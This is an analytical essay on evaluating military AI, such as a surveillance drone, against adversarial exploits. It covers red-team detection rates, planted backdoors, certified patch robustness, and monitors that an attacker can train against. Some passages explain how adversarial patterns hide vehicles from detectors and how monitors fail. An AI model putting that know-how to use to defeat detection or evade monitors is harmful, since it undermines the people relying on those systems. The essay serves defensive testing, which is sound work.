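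Some of GAO's proposals would give testers more time without delaying a weapon. In December 2025 the agency recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans how to buy a system, and test repeatedly as the design develops. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the audit's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. It has since withdrawn DOT&E's public reports, which makes outside scrutiny harder. Terrill, who describes the withdrawal, also reports that the office's budget fell by nearly 80%.

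### The audit of ten AI projects

Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to AI. A January 2026 Pentagon memo set the goal of becoming an "AI-first" force, and the department gave a new board the power to waive internal requirements that slow adoption. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons, which is required by law, but many of the detailed procedures for testing AI are departmental policy and easier to set aside.

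According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO auditors surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets, for a report of 14 October 2026. They asked about six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon had set out in a 2021 memo. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not match them.

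Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, which means those teams had at least looked for them. The other four projects might be safer, or nobody might have examined them closely. Some of the ten were also at an early stage. The tenets are broad principles, so a project could follow all of them and still have a model that fails against a simple roof pattern.

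The office that helps projects apply the tenets is understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of its ten posts were filled in February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but by 22 October it had done neither.

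Hegseth holds that military AI is a race and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". If so, the army will issue systems with flaws that nobody on its side has found, and will have to discover many of them in service. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment.

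## How much confidence an autonomy test result can carry

A commander deciding whether to rely on the surveillance drone needs to know how often it will succeed in a war, when the enemy may be using a secret exploit. Let s₀ be its chance of success on a mission when the enemy has no working exploit, and s₁ its chance when the enemy uses one. Let q be the chance that the enemy holds a working exploit and uses it. Then

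expected success = (1 − q)·s₀ + q·s₁

Suppose a system's success rate is 0.95 when the adversary does not use an exploit (s₀) and 0.10 when it does (s₁). The expected success rate is 0.865 if the probability that the adversary uses an exploit (q) is 0.1, 0.695 if q is 0.3, and 0.525 if q is 0.5.

Ordinary tests narrow the range for s₀ but provide little information about q, because a pattern stored on an enemy's computer has no effect on the army's trials. Even if the army knew s₀ exactly, expected success could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.95. If s₀ is 0.95 and q is 0.3, raising s₀ to 0.99 adds less than three percentage points to expected success, while cutting q to 0.2 adds 8.5.

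The commander faces a 70% chance of a war in which the drone nearly always works and a 30% chance of one in which it nearly always fails, at least until the army finds a repair. The average success rate is 0.695, but a drone that failed on about three missions in ten in any war would have the same average.

### What a clean red-team search is worth

A red team's search does give some information about q. Suppose that an enemy with an exploit will use it, and that the team would find the exploit with probability d. The team will find nothing if there is no exploit, which has probability 1 − q, or if there is one and the team misses it, which has probability q(1 − d). These add up to 1 − qd, so after a clean search

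new q = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The table starts from q = 0.3 and keeps the same values of s₀ and s₁.

| Chance that the team would find the exploit (d) | q after a clean search | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

To bring q down to 0.05, the team would need a d of about 0.88.

The formula applies only to a search that finds nothing. If the team finds a flaw and engineers repair it, the enemy may lose an exploit, but the army has also learned that its software has flaws of that kind. The repairs to KataGo did not hold, so the army should have a new team search the repaired version before it lowers its estimate of q.

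A clean result also loses value over time. If an enemy without an exploit has a 10% chance of acquiring one each year, q will rise from 0.18 back to 0.3 in about a year and a half.

### What could justify a value for d

A clean result doesn't show how likely the team was to find a flaw if one existed, since a careless team and a thorough one may both report finding nothing. The army needs separate evidence of how good the team is at finding flaws.

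The army could estimate d, the chance that its red team finds a flaw that is present, by planting flaws for the team to find. The National Academies committee suggests a similar test for monitors, using a simulated backdoor attack to check whether a monitor detects it. Suppose another group plants a different flaw in each of 20 copies of the model, and the red team finds 10. That suggests a d of 0.5, with a 95% confidence range of about 0.27 to 0.73. If the army put the chance of a flaw in the real model at 0.3 before searching it, the chance after a clean search, q, would be between 0.10 and 0.24. These figures are probably optimistic, since an enemy will prefer flaws that the army is bad at finding.

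Searches for flaws known to exist give less reason for confidence. Two new attackers failed to find an effective way to beat the most heavily repaired version of KataGo at a setting where another attacker won most of its games. If a year of red teaming found secret exploits only as often as outsiders rediscovered the BUSBY group's exploits, q would fall from 0.30 to 0.29.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that few proven techniques exist for testing an autonomous system's exploitable weaknesses. It also warns that adversarial tests depend on assumptions about the enemy, and that enemies hide their plans and mislead observers. A single figure for d would therefore look more precise than it is.

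The army may not need an exact value for d. Suppose crewed aircraft would succeed on 75% of the same missions. The drone does better if 0.95 − 0.85q is more than 0.75, so q must be below about 0.24. Starting from q = 0.3, a clean search is enough if d is at least 0.28. The army can then debate whether its team is that good, which is easier than agreeing on an exact value. It still has to defend the starting figure of 0.3, which comes from judgement about the enemy.

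Testers can instead measure how long an attack takes to develop. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, recommends comparing the time an enemy needs to develop an exploit with the time the army needs to counter it. Suppose the enemy needs 60 days to defeat each new version of the drone's software, and every 90 days the army issues a new version that makes the old exploit useless. The enemy then has a working exploit for the last 30 days of every 90, but would never have one if the army issued a new version every 45 days.

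If a red team takes 60 days to find a working attack, a better attacker might still take only 20. Some roof patterns may also survive an update, so Porter and colleagues propose that testers try attacks built for old versions on new ones. They expect the enemy to adapt faster than the army, because only the army must recheck everything the model does after each change.

### Guarantees against attacks nobody has tried

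Certified robustness can rule out attacks that no tester has thought of, as long as they stay within a defined set of changes to the input. In the simplified model from the first section, changing each of an image's n numbers by at most ε can lower the score by at most εwn, where w is the size of each weight. If the score exceeds the threshold for reporting a vehicle by more than that, no such change can hide the vehicle. With 196,608 numbers between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.001 and a score 2 above the threshold, the guarantee covers every change of up to about 1% of each number's range. Software can calculate similar limits for a real network, although they usually get looser at each layer.

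A painted roof changes a few pixels a great deal, so defending against it requires a different kind of guarantee. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes a method that covers parts of the picture with masks, sized and overlapped so that at least one completely covers any patch of a given size, wherever it is.

The program first classifies the picture under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer, because at least one came from a picture with the patch hidden. If the answer under one mask differs from most of the others, the program keeps that mask and adds a second one in every position. It accepts the different answer only if that answer stays the same under every second mask. A wrong answer caused by the patch will change when the second mask covers the patch. The guarantee holds for any picture that the model would classify correctly,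 without a patch, under every pair of masks.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly. For 62.1% of the pictures, it could guarantee a correct answer whatever an attacker put in one square patch covering 2% of the image. This guarantee is much stronger evidence than a failed attack because it includes patches nobody has designed yet. Later methods may have improved on these figures.

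The guarantee does not cover the other 37.9% of pictures, larger patches, or two patches in different places. An enemy who knows this can paint one patch on a vehicle's bonnet and another on its roof. The guarantee also applies only to naming the main object in a photograph, which is easier than finding every vehicle in a drone's video. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, a patch covering 2% is about 36 pixels wide. A lorry seen from high up may be smaller than that, and the mask would then hide the lorry along with the patch.

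*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. It works best on short programs with exact rules. Engineers might prove that the weapons-release program mentioned earlier never allows a release when the reported position is outside the approved area. The proof would not cover cases where an enemy feeds the drone a false position or an officer enters the wrong boundary. Engineers also cannot prove that the drone finds every lorry unless they can define mathematically what a lorry looks like.

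### Limiting the damage

The army can raise s₁, the drone's chance of success when the enemy uses an exploit, even if it can't put a limit on q. If s₁ rises from 0.10 to 0.60, expected success at q = 0.3 rises from 0.695 to 0.845. The drone would then succeed 60% of the time even if the enemy certainly had an exploit.

Testers can measure s₁ by imitating an exploit's effect, as in the missing-vehicle trial described earlier. If the real exploit does no more damage than the imitation, the measured value is a lower limit on expected success, whatever the value of q.

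A second sensor is one way to raise s₁. Suppose a heat camera finds 65% of lorries by itself and the roof pattern doesn't affect it. If the drone marks every vehicle that either camera finds, it will find at least 65% of the painted lorries, though it will also raise more false alarms. This works only if the cameras use separate software, since a pattern that fools one camera might also mislead a model that combines both pictures. The enemy might also find a cover that hides the lorry's heat.

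A simple backup program can take over flying or firing when the learned software goes outside set limits, but backups can have flaws of their own. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a case in which experts analysed how an uncrewed aircraft's neural network control software and its human operators shared control before a test flight. The programme had already passed its required safety reviews, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The limits meant to keep the aircraft flying safely were inadequate, and the manoeuvre for handing control to a person might have been unsafe. A backup also can't help when the drone fails to detect a lorry, because a road that appears empty doesn't breach any of the set limits.

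A monitor might notice that the drone's input is unusual. The Defense Science Board (2024), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommends software that warns operators when an AI system meets information unlike its training data. Porter and colleagues propose a separate "immune system" that engineers can update without changing the model they have already certified. They concede that an attacker can train against the monitor too. False alarms are another problem. If the drone examines 1,000 scenes an hour and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the crew will get ten false warnings an hour and may soon ignore every warning.

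Monitoring in service can't reveal an exploit that the enemy hasn't used, but it can shorten the time an exploit works once the enemy starts using it. Suppose the enemy uses its roof pattern from the first day of a 60-day campaign. The drone succeeds on about 81% of its missions if the army repairs the software after 10 days, and on 53% if the repair takes 30 days. These are averages over the whole campaign, and the repair doesn't help units that lose sight of an attack before it is made.

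Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks AI updates may have to arrive within hours or days during a war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he suggests training people to test updates in combat units, since sending each one to a central test site would take too long. Those testers would still have to recheck the model's ordinary performance after each change.

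### How far to rely on autonomy

Many testing specialists want tests to start earlier and continue throughout a system's life. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends common simulation tools and threat models, and continuing discussion among developers, testers and operators about what to measure. CNAS's *Military AI Model Practices for Test and Evaluation* (2024) calls for independent red teams and specific tests of attacks on data and models. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient". He works for Scale AI, which develops AI evaluations and so has a commercial interest in more testing, but his argument is sound for any system that changes after its test.

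Operators can reveal problems that simulations miss. DARPA's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When it flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off because of the same unusual behaviour that had impressed its developers. Josh Wallin, who wrote the 2025 CNAS report, uses this case to argue for involving operators long before the final tests. The case also shows that simulated trials can overestimate s₀, even with no enemy exploit.

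The Defense Science Board wants continuous testing and continuous assessment of threats, though it accepts that predictions of future threats will never be fully accurate. Continuous testing would shorten the delay between an enemy's first use of a new method and the army's first test against it. But the board suggests that software for recognising major military targets may not need regular updates, because the targets and sensors change slowly, and it considers present test methods generally adequate for such software. That seems too optimistic for the surveillance drone, because an enemy may calculate a new roof pattern every week for a lorry that stays the same for 20 years.

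Advocates of faster fielding think waiting is the greater danger. In its January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) tells officials to get the latest commercial AI models to troops within 30 days of public release. It wants operator feedback within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing as "operational risks".

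Using a system against real opponents can expose weaknesses that earlier trials missed. Porter and colleagues cite OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. In 2018 professional players found a way to beat it within a single game. A retrained version beat the world champions 2–0 the next year, but after a few days of public play some people had learned to beat it consistently. Its developers could learn from those defeats, but an army would learn in the same way only if the enemy used its exploit early.

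The 30-day target also gives an enemy an advantage, because anyone with access to a public model can start looking for its weaknesses on the day of release, up to a month before the troops receive it. If an army uses the model to summarise captured documents, the enemy may already know how to mislead it. Each update needs testing too, and in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue that testing is already falling behind fielding. They support rapid updates, partly because "No test fully anticipates a wily opponent", but also want strong independent testing.

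The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Shanahan wants updates within hours but warns that rushing systems out to compete with China is risky because some won't work as intended. Wallin, who wants better tests, worries about treating every AI system alike, since personnel-records software doesn't need the same tests as a weapon.

A more cautious approach is to assume the enemy already has a working exploit, which means setting q to 1. Security specialists call this *assumed breach*. Porter and colleagues say that, applied strictly, it would rule out fully autonomous systems in combat. They would rather design systems to make a ready exploit less likely, though they also want planners to consider what would happen if every autonomous system failed. Their position is a reasonable objection to a general ban, since going without autonomy has drawbacks too, but it is not evidence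 that q is small.

The army could instead decide task by task, according to what happens when the drone fails. It might use the drone to watch a road that patrols also check, because missing a lorry there would do limited harm. It should not rely on the drone alone to judge whether the road is clear for a convoy. A weapon that chooses its own targets would need an even stronger case, because an exploit might make it attack the wrong people.

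Porter and colleagues recommend extending a system's authority gradually, as hospitals do with junior doctors. The army would first approve the least risky task under human supervision, while the system recorded what it would have done with more authority. This should reveal many ordinary mistakes before they cause harm. But good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence about q, because an enemy can hold back an exploit until the army has given the system a task worth disrupting.

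### Why a shared model is different

The formula applies to any weapon, since every weapon has weaknesses that its owner hasn't found. How serious such a weakness is depends on how many units fail together and how easily the enemy can repeat the attack.

Suppose the army has 100 drones on separate surveillance missions, each with a 69.5% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that fewer than half succeed is less than one in 50,000. If they all run the same model, there is a probability q, here 0.3, that the enemy has an exploit that works on all of them, in which case only about ten succeed. The average number of successes is the same in both cases, but in the second the army could lose nearly all its surveillance on the same day.

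Human crews also make mistakes, but they differ in training and attention, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. An enemy who knows the weak spot in a tank's armour still has to hit it on each tank, whereas an enemy with a roof pattern that fools the AI only has to paint it on each lorry.

Older weapons can also share a weakness. Russian jamming affected every Excalibur shell that relied on GPS, so military AI differs from them only in degree. But an enemy with few jammers can jam only a few places, and the army can often detect the signal. A roof pattern that hides lorries from an AI may give no warning until somebody notices that lorries are missing.

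Using two different models reduces the chance of losing every drone. Suppose the army divides its drones equally between two models, and the enemy has an independent 30% chance of holding an exploit against each. The chance of losing nearly all the drones falls from 30% to 9%, but the chance of losing at least half rises from 30% to 51%. This helps the army if half the drones can do the essential work, but hurts it if it needs nearly all of them. The Go programs shared a weakness despite having different developers, so the army would also need evidence that its two models fail in different ways.

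### A sample test statement

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the American government now makes assurance a contract term and requires AI to hold up beyond expected conditions. That requirement is hard to judge unless the test report names the conditions it covers. A report on the drone should state what kind of attacker the testers assumed, what access the red team had, how hard it searched, and when the result expires. With invented figures, it might read:

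> In 300 independent flights over ordinary country, in summer and winter, software version 4.2 missed no vehicles. Its miss rate in those conditions is below 1%, at 95% confidence. The red team assumed an enemy who has a stolen copy of the model and can put one printed pattern of up to one square metre on a vehicle's roof. Six people with the model's weights and source code searched for 12 weeks, using about 2,900 working hours and 2,000 GPU-days, and found no pattern that hid a vehicle outdoors. In a separate exercise, the same team found 10 of 20 flaws that another group had planted in copies of the model. The team did not look for backdoors, test larger or multiple patterns, or attack the radio link. When testers made the software drop every vehicle on one stretch of road, all 30 crews noticed within five minutes, but crews may take longer to notice a less obvious failure. These results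 do not set an upper limit on the chance that an enemy holds a working exploit. They expire 18 months after the test, or sooner if engineers change the model or camera or if anyone demonstrates a new attack on a similar system.
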